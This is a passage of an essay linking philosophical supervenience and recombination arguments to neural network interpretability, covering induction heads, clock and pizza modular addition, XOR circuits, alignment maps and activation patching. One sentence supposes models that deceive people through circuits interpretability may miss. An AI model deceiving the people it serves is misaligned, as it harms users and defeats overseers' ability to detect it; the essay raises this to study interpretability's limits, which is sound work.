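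In networks, activations are a problem case. In the small network, h2 has inner weights of 1 and −10, so its activation is 5 only if its incoming value is 15. Its weights and activation together therefore restrict a value outside the unit, much as charge restricts the field. A researcher who moves only the unit can't assume it will keep that activation, unless they set the value directly, as in activation patching. Moving the whole network along with its input avoids the problem.

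### The tallest person in the world

Moyer's result also covers many relational properties. Having a brother is relational, but we can preserve it by duplicating a large enough chunk of the world, such as a person and the lives of that person's parents and their sons. Moyer calls a property "local" if the intrinsic properties of some chunk of space and time around a thing settle whether the thing has it. Recombination works for all local properties, so the kinds of supervenience coincide for them too.

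Being the tallest person in the world is different. Suppose that Bob is the tallest in his world at 7 feet 11 inches and Sue is the tallest in hers at 8 feet 5 inches. No world can contain duplicates of both and have each be the tallest. Copying Bob's entire world along with him doesn't help, because he is the tallest only if there is nobody besides the people in his world, and adding Sue makes that false. The missing fact is that these are all the people there are. Moyer, following the philosopher David Armstrong, calls this a fact of totality.

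Moyer argues that where weak supervenience holds without strong supervenience, the base always leaves out something of this sort. For example, being the tallest weakly supervenes on height, since if two people in the same world have the same height and one is the tallest, so is the other. It doesn't strongly supervene on height alone, but it does once the base also includes the height of the tallest person in that person's world.

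The philosophical literature on laws of nature contains a similar clause. On some views inspired by David Hume, a law is just a pattern in everything that happens. Segal's *Half-Hearted Humeanism* explains that on such a view, nobody could discover that something is a law by inspecting a struck match as it lights. Even someone who inspected every event would still have to know that there were no others.

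For properties that recombination doesn't preserve, we can still derive individual supervenience from global supervenience by including relations in the individual's base. Robert Stalnaker proved a version of this in 1996, and Moyer extended it to cover relations between things. The proof starts with a complete description of a world, which lists every individual with its B-properties and its B-relations to the others, and adds that nothing else exists. Replacing one individual, a, with a blank gives a description of a's position in its world. If b in another world also fits the blank, the two worlds must match in B throughout, with b in a's place. Global supervenience then implies that b has the same A-properties as a.

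So if behaviour globally supervenes on a network's low-level facts, a component's behaviour strongly supervenes on its position in the whole network. But we have to describe every other component to state that position fully, so the theorem does not save a researcher any work.

Paull and Sider prove a related result, that any claim about the pattern of A-properties is equivalent to a long list of complete B-descriptions joined by "or". Some philosophers have concluded from this that A-properties must be definable from B-properties. Leuenberger (2018), in *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility*, argues that this conclusion requires an upper limit on how many things a world can contain, and that there is no such limit. His objection does not apply to a network with a fixed architecture, which has finitely many possible weight settings because a computer stores each weight with a fixed number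 of digits. We could in principle define "refuses this request" by listing every setting that leads to a refusal. But a billion 16-bit weights have 2^16,000,000,000 settings, and even a complete list would not show what the settings that lead to a refusal have in common.

Moyer concludes that both weak and global supervenience are useless, because stating the dependence itself is more informative. Physicists give the formula for gravitational force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², rather than remarking that the force supervenes on masses and distances. We likewise already have the formula for a network's output, so saying that the output supervenes on the weights adds nothing to what we know about the whole network. But the debate helps us see what we need to add before we can make a claim about a part.

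### Two networks side by side

Philosophers have to assume that recombined worlds exist. For simple networks, we can build them. Take two networks with the same number of layers, each layer followed by ReLU. Suppose that at some layer the first multiplies its activations h by a matrix of weights W, and the second multiplies its activations k by a matrix V. In a wider network, we can stack h on top of k and multiply both by a single matrix with W in the top left corner, V in the bottom right corner, and zeros elsewhere. This is called a block-diagonal matrix. Because of the zeros, no activation in one half affects the other half, so this layer computes

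ReLU(W·h) in its upper half and ReLU(V·k) in its lower half.

If we do this at every layer and give each half its original input, every activation is the same as before. Two networks with 1,000 units per layer combine into one with 2,000 units per layer. Each of its matrices has 4 million entries, of which 2 million are the added zeros. If one network has fewer layers, we can add layers that pass its values along unchanged.

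Take two small networks in which a hidden unit computes ReLU(x) and the input is 3. The first outputs 10 plus the unit's value, and the second outputs 10 minus the unit's value.

| | Unit u, first network | Unit u′, second network |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on its input | 1 | 1 |
| Activation | 3 | 3 |
| Weight from the unit to the output | +1 | −1 |
| Output | 13 | 7 |
| Output if we force the unit to 0 | 10 | 10 |

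The combined network contains both u and u′ and has two outputs, 13 and 7. The units have the same inner weight and activation, but u raises its output by 3 and u′ lowers its by 3. This is the mixed world in Moyer's proof. Exchanging u and u′ preserves everything intrinsic to the units but not what they do to the outputs.

Global supervenience therefore fails if the base contains only the intrinsic properties of the components, but it still holds if the base also includes the connections between them. The swap then changes the base, because u connects to its output with weight +1 and u′ connects to its own with weight −1. Exchanging the outputs as well wouldn't avoid this, since the two weights would still differ. So behaviour supervenes on low-level facts partly because those facts include the wiring, which we leave out when we describe a component on its own.

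If we count the outgoing weight as part of the unit, as with h2 earlier, u and u′ are not duplicates, but we can restore the example by adding a layer. If u feeds a second unit m, and u′ feeds m′, each with a weight of +1, and the output adds m in one network and subtracts m′ in the other, then u and u′ have the same outgoing weights but still push their outputs in opposite directions. To rule out such examples, the component would have to extend to the output.

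Even that isn't enough, because other units may feed into the same path. Suppose that m computes ReLU(u − v), where v is a unit elsewhere in the network. When u is 3 and v is 0, m is 3. If v is 4 instead, m is 0, and small changes to u have no effect. Copying u, m and the output copies everything along the path, but u raises the output only if nothing like v suppresses m. We therefore also need a version of a totality fact, which states that nothing else in the network interferes.

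In a small network, we can check this clause by reading every weight that leads into m. In a large trained network, nearly all of those weights are nonzero, so the clause is literally false. We have to replace it with a claim about size, for example that the total interference never changes m by more than some amount. That claim concerns every other component and every input, so we can't establish it by studying only u and m.

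A language model's choice of its next token is the closest match to Bob and Sue. When the software always picks the most probable token, it picks the one with the highest score. Suppose a circuit gives "Mary" a score of 8. The model answers "Mary" only if none of the tens of thousands of other tokens has a higher score. An unrelated component could change the answer by adding 9 to the score of "John". The circuit's effect on the score of "Mary" would stay the same, so a claim about that score is safer than a claim about the answer.

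Moyer doubts that anything philosophers care about depends on totality facts, because such dependence seems superficial. If a twelve-foot person existed far from Earth, the tallest person on Earth would no longer be the tallest in the universe, but you would still believe that two plus two is four. This is plausible for people, who have no connection to most of the universe, but less plausible for components of a network, because a final comparison combines the effects of all of them.

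### A head that needs an earlier head

The induction heads described earlier are a real case resembling Paull and Sider's example. When "Aunt" recurs in a text that contained "Aunt Sally", an induction head usually can't supply "Sally" on its own. It relies on an earlier attention head, called a previous-token head, which records at each position the token that came just before it. At the position of "Sally", it records "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head searches for a position with the record "Aunt", finds "Sally", and raises that token's score.

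Let P be the property of having the weights of such an induction head, Q the property of having the weights of a matching previous-token head, and M the property of continuing repeated phrases.

| | Network 1: later head | Network 1: earlier head | Network 2: later head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has P | yes | no | yes |
| Has Q | no | yes | no |
| Has M | yes | no | no |

The later heads in the two networks have identical weights, but the one in Network 2 has no record to search for because Network 2 has no earlier head of the right kind. Someone who looked only at the later head's weights could work out what it would do with such a record, but not whether it would get one.

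The real case is more demanding than Paull and Sider's example, where it is enough that something in the world has Q. M requires a network to have both heads, and the previous-token head must also come before the induction head, so that its records arrive in time, and write them in a form the induction head can use.

The two later heads also differ from u and u′ in that their activations usually don't match on a text with a repeated phrase. Their weights are the same, but only one head finds the record. A researcher who examined the activations on such a text might therefore notice that the heads differ. Examining u and u′ internally on the input in that example would reveal no difference, because their weights and activations both match.

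### Width, normalisation and training

The block-diagonal construction doubles the width of the network, so if we consider only networks with a fixed architecture, the combined network is not among them and we can't assume that recombination works. For example, in the set of all networks with a single hidden unit, no network contains two hidden units that could disagree. Whether a unit raises or lowers the output therefore trivially satisfies weak supervenience, even if the base contains only what is intrinsic to the unit. Strong supervenience still fails, since u and u′ belong to different networks in this set. Weak supervenience can hold without strong supervenience here because the set doesn't include the combined network.

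Metaphysicians have a similar difficulty with space. Leuenberger compares recombination to cutting, copying and pasting, which we can repeat as often as we like, and he regards any limit on the number of copies as arbitrary. Segal adds that the size and shape of spacetime must permit the combination. A limit on a network's width is not arbitrary, because engineers choose the width and the hardware has to accommodate it. But the limit is of little help to a researcher who studies one fixed architecture, because it prevents some duplicates from being combined in one network but doesn't ensure that they behave alike in separate networks.

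Normalisation is a more serious obstacle. Most transformers repeatedly rescale the activations at each position according to their overall size. A common method divides each activation by the square root of the average of their squares. If the activations are 3 and 4, the divisor is √12.5, or about 3.54, and the results are about 0.85 and 1.13. If this network is combined with another whose activations are 0 and 10, the divisor for all four numbers is √31.25, or about 5.59, and the first two results fall to about 0.54 and 0.72. The second network has changed the first one's results even though no weight connects them.

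Normalising each half separately would make the construction work again, but it would change the architecture. The interference also disappears if both halves have the same average size, as they do when we combine two copies of one network and give them the same input. In general, though, a unit's normalised activation depends on all the activations normalised with it, including those of otherwise unrelated components. It is therefore not intrinsic to the unit, even though the computer stores it as a single number for that unit.

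A similar argument comes up in debates about motion. Suppose a world contains two perfectly uniform spheres, one spinning and one still. It seems that we could isolate each one and get two worlds that differ only in whether the sphere spins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contingency of Humean Supervenience* gives a reply for those who think that motion depends partly on laws and that laws are patterns in the whole world. On their view, removing everything else may change the laws, so we can't assume that the isolated sphere is still spinning. A thing can lose a property when everything else is removed, even if the property seemed to belong to it alone.

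We might also doubt that anyone would ever come across the combined network. Ordinary training starts with random weights and adjusts them by small amounts, so it is very unlikely to end with two million zeros in exactly the right places. Even if an engineer set the zeros by hand, further training would usually start to connect the two halves. This doesn't affect the argument if we are asking only which networks are possible. But Moyer notes that there are as many kinds of supervenience as there are kinds of possibility, and that his proof covers only the broadest kind.

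A researcher may care only about networks that training is likely to produce. Among those, components with the same weights might behave alike much more reliably than one would expect from the recombination argument. A head with the weights of an induction head needs a previous-token head to work, so training is unlikely to produce those weights unless a previous-token head is developing too. Finding them in a trained model may therefore be good evidence that the model continues repeated phrases. That inference would rely on facts about training rather than on supervenience, and we would have to establish those facts by studying many trained networks. It is weakest for networks that someone has edited, merged or deliberately tampered with, because training did not produce their final arrangement.

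### Hume's dictum

Recombination principles descend from Hume, who held that no object implies the existence of any other if we consider the objects in themselves. In Segal's modern version, for any number of things, any ways they could each be intrinsically, and any arrangement of them in space and time, there could be that many things, of those kinds, in that arrangement. The principle applies to duplicates of things, not to the things themselves. Even if Bob could not have existed without his mother, someone exactly like Bob could still exist without anyone like her.

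This suggests an objection to using recombination on networks at all. Hume's dictum applies to distinct things, and a network's function is not distinct from its architecture and weights, because they define it. So we can't combine one network's weights with another's function, any more than we can combine the sides of a triangle with the angles of a square.

The objection is correct, and it protects global supervenience for whole networks, because no recombination of parts could produce two networks with the same architecture and weights but different functions. But the case of u and u′ only gives a unit and its duplicate different sets of connections, which doesn't separate a network from its function. A unit and its connections are distinct parts of a network, and an engineer can change the connections without changing the unit.

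Segal also argues that anyone who accepts free recombination must accept that causation is usually not intrinsic to the events involved, so whether one event caused another usually depends partly on the rest of the world. In a network, the direct contribution of u to m is u's activation multiplied by the weight between them. Provided that no normalisation comes in between, this contribution would be the same whatever else the network contained. But the effect of u on the output also depends on what happens to m and on everything that m feeds.

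The requirement of distinctness restricts what we can do with overlapping parts. Segal's version allows two duplicates of a person to share an arm, but only if the arm fits both duplicates' descriptions. Circuits in a network often share components in the same way. Suppose one circuit needs a certain connection to be +1 and another needs it to be −1. The two circuits can't share that connection, but we can put them side by side in a wider network, each with its own copy of the connection.

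## Which mechanisms can go with which behaviours

Two networks may have the same or different mechanisms, and the same or different behaviour. Which of these four combinations are possible depends on whether we count the mechanism as the complete low-level state, meaning the architecture and all the weights, or as only a circuit.

Most examples in the grid below come from the small network with hidden units h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 10) and output h1 + c·h2. "Behaviour" here means the outputs on every input x ≥ 0, under exact arithmetic.

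| Mechanism, behaviour | The mechanism is the complete state | The mechanism is a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Same, same | Possible: a network and its exact copy | Possible: h1, in two networks with c = 0 whose second units switch on at different inputs |
| Same, different | **Impossible** | Possible: h1, in one network with c = 0 and another with c = −2 |
| Different, same | Possible: ReLU(x) with an outgoing weight of 1, and ReLU(2x) with an outgoing weight of ½ | Possible: two ways of producing a peak at 10 |
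| Different, different | Possible: c = 0 and c = −2 | Possible: h1 alone when c = 0, and h1 with h2 when c = −2 |

The first of the "two ways of producing a peak" is the small network with c = −2, which takes its input and subtracts twice any excess over 10. The second is a network that computes 10 − ReLU(x − 10) − ReLU(10 − x), which is 10 minus the distance between the input and 10. Both return 4 when x is 4 and 5 when x is 15, and they agree on every other input from zero up.

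Supervenience excludes only one of the eight cases. Excluding any of the others, such as the same circuit with different behaviour, requires evidence about the networks in question.

### One counterexample is enough

The claim that a circuit guarantees a behaviour applies to every network that contains the circuit, so one possible network that has the circuit but lacks the behaviour refutes it. We can call such a network a refuting twin. The network with c = −2 is a refuting twin for the claim that h1 guarantees an output equal to the input.

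Philosophers often argue this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the strategy under Brian McLaughlin's name for it, "argument by appeal to a false implied supervenience thesis". If one kind of property reduces to another, it must also supervene on it. So two things that are alike in the second kind of property but differ in the first are enough to show that the reduction fails, even if no one has worked out its details.

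One of the encyclopedia's examples concerns a simple causal theory of knowledge, on which we know a fact by sight if it causes our belief in the right way. Alvin Goldman's fake barn case is a supposed counterexample. Two drivers each look at a real barn and believe that it is one. The first is in ordinary countryside, but the second is in a district full of barn fronts with nothing behind them and happens to be looking at the only real barn there. Each barn causes the driver's belief in the same way, yet many people think that only the first driver knows that what they see is a barn. If they are right, no theory that mentions only the causal link can be correct, whatever kind of link it specifies.

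The second driver's problem is in the surroundings, as it is for h1 when c is −2. But philosophers disagree about whether many of their counterexamples are possible, whereas we can often build and run a twin network that serves as a counterexample.

A hand-built twin disproves a guarantee about all possible networks, but not a claim about the networks that ordinary training produces or about one particular model.

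The person who made the claim can also respond by enlarging the mechanism so that the twin no longer has it. But if they do this for every new twin, the mechanism may grow until it is the complete state, which has no twin.

We can test the converse claim, that a behaviour requires a certain mechanism, by looking for a network that has the behaviour but lacks the mechanism. This matters for safety. If researchers find the circuit that one model uses to deceive people but don't find it in a second model, the second model may still deceive people by other means.

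### Blackburn's question about mixed worlds

A part can do different things in two different networks even if all its copies within any one network do the same thing. This would be weak individual supervenience without strong individual supervenience. The philosopher Simon Blackburn argued that anyone who accepts this combination must explain why two things that are alike in B but different in A can exist in different worlds but not in the same world. He called the rule against having both in one world a ban on mixed worlds.

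According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Blackburn held that moral properties supervene weakly but not strongly on non-moral ones. On this view, two people in the same world who are alike in every non-moral way can't differ in whether they are good, but two such people in different worlds can. Blackburn asked why this match must hold within each world, and argued that moral realists have more trouble answering than projectivists, who think we project our attitudes onto the world when we make moral judgements.

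We can ask Blackburn's question about neural networks too, and sometimes it has a good answer. In its last step, a transformer multiplies the final activations at each position in a text by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. It uses the same matrix at every position, so two positions with the same final activations must get the same scores if they are in the same network, though they may get different scores in two networks with different matrices. The shared matrix explains the match within a network, as the shared weather did for the two people who asserted that it was raining.

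Separate components often share nothing of this kind. The units u and u′ described earlier have their own outgoing weights, so they need not agree, and the network that combines them is a mixed case like the one in Moyer's proof. If all the heads of a certain type behave alike in one model, it is therefore worth asking why, because the finding may not hold in other models if the reason is particular to that one.

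### Different weights, same function

Some changes to a network's weights never affect its outputs. For example, two units in the same hidden layer can swap places without changing the outputs, as long as each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. This is because the next layer adds up their contributions, and a sum doesn't depend on the order. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 orders, and the network computes the same function with any of them.

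We can also rescale a ReLU unit without changing the network's output, by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number k and dividing its outgoing weights by k. This works because multiplying z by k doesn't change whether it is positive, so ReLU(k·z) = k·ReLU(z). With k = 4, h2 becomes ReLU(4x − 40), and its outgoing weight changes from −2 to −0.5. At x = 15, the unit's activation is 20 instead of 5, but it still contributes −10 to the output. Negative k doesn't work, because a ReLU returns zero for negative values.

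Since k can be any positive number, infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function under exact arithmetic. On a real computer, multiplying by 4 normally doesn't affect the output, because a floating-point number stores a power of two separately from its digits. But multiplying by 3 can change the rounding, and so can reordering the units if it changes the order of addition.

Few people would say that these changes produce a different mechanism. Exchanging two units is like renaming them, and rescaling a unit is like measuring in centimetres instead of inches. The complete state is too detailed to define a mechanism, because it counts such networks as different. We therefore have to choose which differences to ignore, and researchers can reasonably disagree about that.

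### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have had this disagreement about networks that do modular addition, in which sums start again from zero at a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. The networks represented the numbers as points on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that different networks used the circles in different ways.

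The "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues discovered earlier, adds angles. On a twelve-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock.

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is about a quarter of the way from the centre of the circle to the edge, in the direction 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is again one o'clock. For some other pairs that add up to 1, such as 6 and 7, the midpoint is in the opposite direction, 195°, but doubling this gives 390°, which is the same angle as 30°. So the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum are on one line through the centre, and the network can get the answer from which slice of the disc the midpoint is in.

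Each algorithm gives every possible answer c a score, and the network chooses the answer with the highest score. For a circle with frequency k, let w = 2πk/59. The scores are then

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. The extra factor in the pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are, and it is zero if they are opposite each other. On the twelve-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are different. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. The networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent.

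The algorithms also need different operations. The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which a transformer's attention can do. The pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was held constant and so couldn't multiply the inputs. When they isolated a circle in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Small changes to either input also had almost the same effect on this network's scores, a symmetry the clock formula doesn't have. The similarity was 0.99, compared with 0.33 in the standard transformer.

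Both networks learn to add, but they do it by different mechanisms. Their behaviour is the same only if "behaviour" means the answer each network chooses. We have defined it as everything a network outputs, and in that sense their behaviour differs too, because the scores depend on the distance between a and b much more in one network than in the other.

Zhong and colleagues also treated a layer as a black box and listed its outputs for every possible input to confirm that it doubles the angle, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes. This is easy because there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers. It establishes what the layer does on every input without explaining how.

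Two papers from 2025 dispute how different the algorithms are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits may compute in very different ways, but regard both as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connections, which programmers can write with different data structures to get quite different machine code.

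The abstract algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 has a remainder of 3 when we divide it by 7 and a remainder of 10 when we divide it by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, units with one frequency narrow the answer to a group of candidates, and units with other frequencies narrow it to other groups. The correct answer is the only candidate in all the groups.

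McCracken and colleagues prove that this takes few frequencies. By their formula, if there are 59 possible answers and 4 frequencies are chosen at random, there is at least an even chance that the correct answer's score will exceed every other score by more than a tenth of its own value. With 5,900 possible answers, 8 frequencies are enough for the same chance. They also found that the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

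In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the two types of network have nearly the same internal representations. They examined the first layer of units after the attention in a clock model and a pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both models, the units for a given frequency arranged the inputs in a disc, as we would expect from the pizza algorithm, and two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variation.

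Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Each unit in this layer approximately computes cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ) before its ReLU, where φ and ψ are learned constants. If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the layer contains only the sum of the two points on the circle, which gives a disc. If they vary independently, the layer keeps both points, which gives a torus, the surface of a ring. The clock's representation can't occur in either case. Across hundreds of trained networks, φ and ψ were nearly equal in both types of transformer, and the small difference between the types was statistically significant. A simpler network that receives the two numbers side by side learned the torus. Because a disc is a flattened torus, they put all these networks in one family.

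I find this convincing about the first layer, but Zhong and colleagues found that the networks can share a representation there and still differ in their scores. The networks have different weights, nearly matching first-layer representations and the same abstract algorithm, so whether they have the same mechanism depends on which of these we compare.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also say that the clock is plausible in theory but doesn't occur naturally in practice. A clock network built by hand would refute the claim that modular addition requires the pizza's disc or the torus, but not the claim that trained networks always use one of them.

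### Thousands of descriptions of one small network

A single network can also have many descriptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports experiments on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tested every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read every unit in each of these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the unit's activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit.

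One unit can be read as several different gates. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only the second is 1, 0.7 when only the first is 1, and 1.2 when both are 1. If we count any activation above 0.3 as "on", the unit computes OR. With a threshold of 0.6 it copies the first input, and with a threshold of 1 it computes AND. A reading passes the test only if we can also interpret the later units consistently with it, but many readings still pass.

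The researchers then started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Suppose the algorithm first works out whether at least one input is 1, and they think a certain unit stores the result. To test this, they use activation patching to give that unit the value it has when the network runs on another input. They then check whether the output changes as the algorithm's output would if its stored result were replaced in the same way. The proportion of such tests that a network passes is its interchange intervention accuracy. The researchers tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

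A network with six hidden units had 45,702 descriptions in total. Most were incompatible with each other, which the paper defines as giving different algorithms or putting the same algorithm in different places. When the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one description by the first approach, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one by the second.

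This may have happened because XOR is so simple. It has only four inputs, apart from the small random noise that the researchers added, so it rules out few descriptions. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer descriptions, which is some evidence for this explanation, though the decrease was no longer significant beyond four gates. But a more complex task doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

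All of this is consistent with supervenience. An exact copy of the XOR network would have the same 45,702 descriptions, so the weights determine which descriptions pass the tests, but they don't narrow these down to one that we could call *the* mechanism.

Some of the descriptions may not compete. If two circuits can each compute XOR alone, one may simply be a spare. The unit in our example distinguishes both the cases that OR distinguishes and those that AND distinguishes, so describing it as one of these gates is wrong only if we say that the gate is all it computes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also mentions that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions. Anyone who only wants predictions can use either. Two descriptions of a network that agree only on the tested inputs are not interchangeable in this way.

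### Matching any algorithm to any network

In the XOR experiments, each variable of the algorithm had to match particular units. Networks often spread information over many units, so researchers usually allow a more flexible match. They apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations and look for the variable in one part of the result. To test the match, they replace that part with its value from another input, undo the map, and let the network finish.

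Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, this test excludes almost nothing. Under five assumptions, there is a map that matches any algorithm for a task to any network that does the task, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
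2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units in enough layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network does the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations at each layer identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute the value of the algorithm's variable from the activations and store it in the chosen place. If someone then changes that value, the inverse map can produce activations that make the network give the same output as the algorithm would. Much of the algorithm can therefore be in the map rather than the network.

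The second assumption fails in our two-unit example, where all negative inputs produce the same hidden activations, zero and zero. But Sutter and colleagues show that it almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can also fail in theory, though they cite evidence that language models can produce all their possible outputs in practice.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity on real networks. In one task, the network had to supply the right name in sentences like the earlier one about John handing milk to somebody. Their algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was mentioned first or second.

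They tested this algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learned the task. With a complex non-linear map, the algorithm still matched models of every size, including untrained models with random weights. The accuracy was 100 per cent for the untrained models but lower for the small models after training, possibly because their activations had become less varied, which made the information harder to extract with the map.

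These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network does the task. The untrained models are also refuting twins, because they pass the test for containing the algorithm that completes such sentences, yet they can't complete them. So passing this test with such a powerful map doesn't guarantee the behaviour.

The maps couldn't match everything in practice. In another task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were of the same kind, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. One algorithm for this copied the first vector and then worked out the answer in one step. Its accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent with every type of map, about what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues' further experiments suggest that their map was too small, since the network's activations seemed to contain the first vector.

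### Putnam's rock

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about computers. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that has a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. We watch a rock for four seconds, and its exact physical state differs slightly each second. We call these states r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock has gone through A, B, A and B, as the automaton would. We can use the same trick for any other automaton. If this is all that implementation requires, we learn nothing about a brain or a computer from the fact that it implements a certain program.

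Chalmers replied in 1996 that to implement an automaton, an object must also be disposed to make the right transitions in circumstances that didn't arise. Putnam's definitions cover only the four states that the rock happened to be in. Chalmers recognised that this requirement doesn't exclude every trivial case, because an object containing a reliable clock and a dial could still implement many simple automata. He therefore focused on automata whose states have several parts, and required each part to correspond to a separate part of the object.

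Interchange interventions partly satisfy his first requirement, because they test what the network would do if a value were different. The complex maps still passed these tests. But the tests use only values that the network would produce on some input, so a match could still fail with other values.

Chalmers's second requirement would exclude many more matches. In a network, each variable in the algorithm would need its own set of neurons. When Sutter and colleagues imposed this condition, accuracy was generally lowest, even in trained networks. But a network may compute a variable and spread it across neurons that also do other things, as in superposition, and a strict rule about separate parts would wrongly exclude such cases.

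### Restricting the descriptions

The most common restriction on alignment maps is that they must be linear, so that they can rotate or reflect the activations but can't do more complicated calculations. This seems to help. As the largest Pythia model learned to complete the sentences, the linear map's accuracy rose along with the model's own performance and came close to 100 per cent only when training was complete. But requiring a linear map means assuming that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that they sometimes don't. A researcher who accepts only linear maps could miss a variable that a network uses. Even linear maps sometimes had higher accuracy than the network had on the task, so they may have been doing some of the task themselves.

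Another restriction is to prefer the simplest description. In the XOR experiments, this didn't single out one description, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* asks why we should reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more node. The simplest description that fits the tested inputs can also be false. For the small network with c = −2, for example, that description is "the output equals the input", which is wrong for other inputs. We could measure simplicity in a way that accounts for accuracy on all inputs, such as by how short a proof the description allows, but then someone has to find the proof.

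We could also require a description to account for everything in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* recommends looking at stricter versions of causal abstraction, which require researchers to show that whatever they leave out has no causal effect. This would make it harder to ignore h2. But in a large network, where nearly every component has some effect, the description might have to be almost as long as the list of weights.

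Another option is to test whether the description correctly predicts new cases. Sutter and colleagues found that their maps worked on new sentences that used the same names as the training sentences, but accuracy was low when the names were different. This is good evidence that the maps captured something about particular names rather than a general procedure in the network.

Prediction is probably the best of these restrictions for a researcher who wants to know what a network will do, because it tests that directly. But the researcher has to decide how the new cases should differ from the old ones. Sutter and colleagues' maps would have passed a test that varied only the sentences, and a map that passed with new names might still fail on longer sentences or in another language.

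## Experiments that move activations and components into new contexts

The recombination argument put duplicates of a component into new surroundings and asked whether they would still do the same thing. Interpretability researchers do something similar with trained networks. They copy activations from one run into another, remove components, and connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. They usually want to find out which part of a network produces some behaviour, but their results are also evidence about whether a component's role is its own or depends on its surroundings. (Reading the experiments in this way is our own step.)

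### One pair of prompts, step by step

Activation patching is the most common of these experiments. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it using two landmarks. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain layer of neurons helps the model recall where a landmark is.

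1. In the source run, the researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the layer's activations.
2. In the base run, the researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt as far as that layer.
3. At that layer, called the site, the researcher overwrites the activations with the saved ones.
4. The rest of the network computes as usual from there, and the researcher compares the output with "Rome".

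If the model now answers "Paris", the layer seems to matter for recalling the location, at least for these prompts. Often the answer stays the same but the score for "Paris" rises relative to "Rome", so researchers usually measure the difference between the two scores.

Many experiments pair a prompt on which the model does a task with a corrupted version on which it fails. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying activations from the successful run into the corrupted one tests which of them are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying activations from the corrupted run into the successful one tests which ones the behaviour needs.

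We can do the same with the small network from earlier, using 15 as the source input and 4 as the base input. The network has hidden units h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 10), and with c = −2 it returns h1 − 2·h2.

| Units replaced | h1 | h2 | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| h1 | 15 | 0 | 15 | +11 |
| h2 | 4 | 5 | −6 | −10 |
| Both | 15 | 5 | 5 | +1 |

Replacing both units makes the hidden layer identical to the source run's, so the output is identical too. Replacing only one gives a mix of values from the two runs. No input sets h1 to 4 and h2 to 5, because h2 is 5 only when x is 15, and h1 is then 15 as well.

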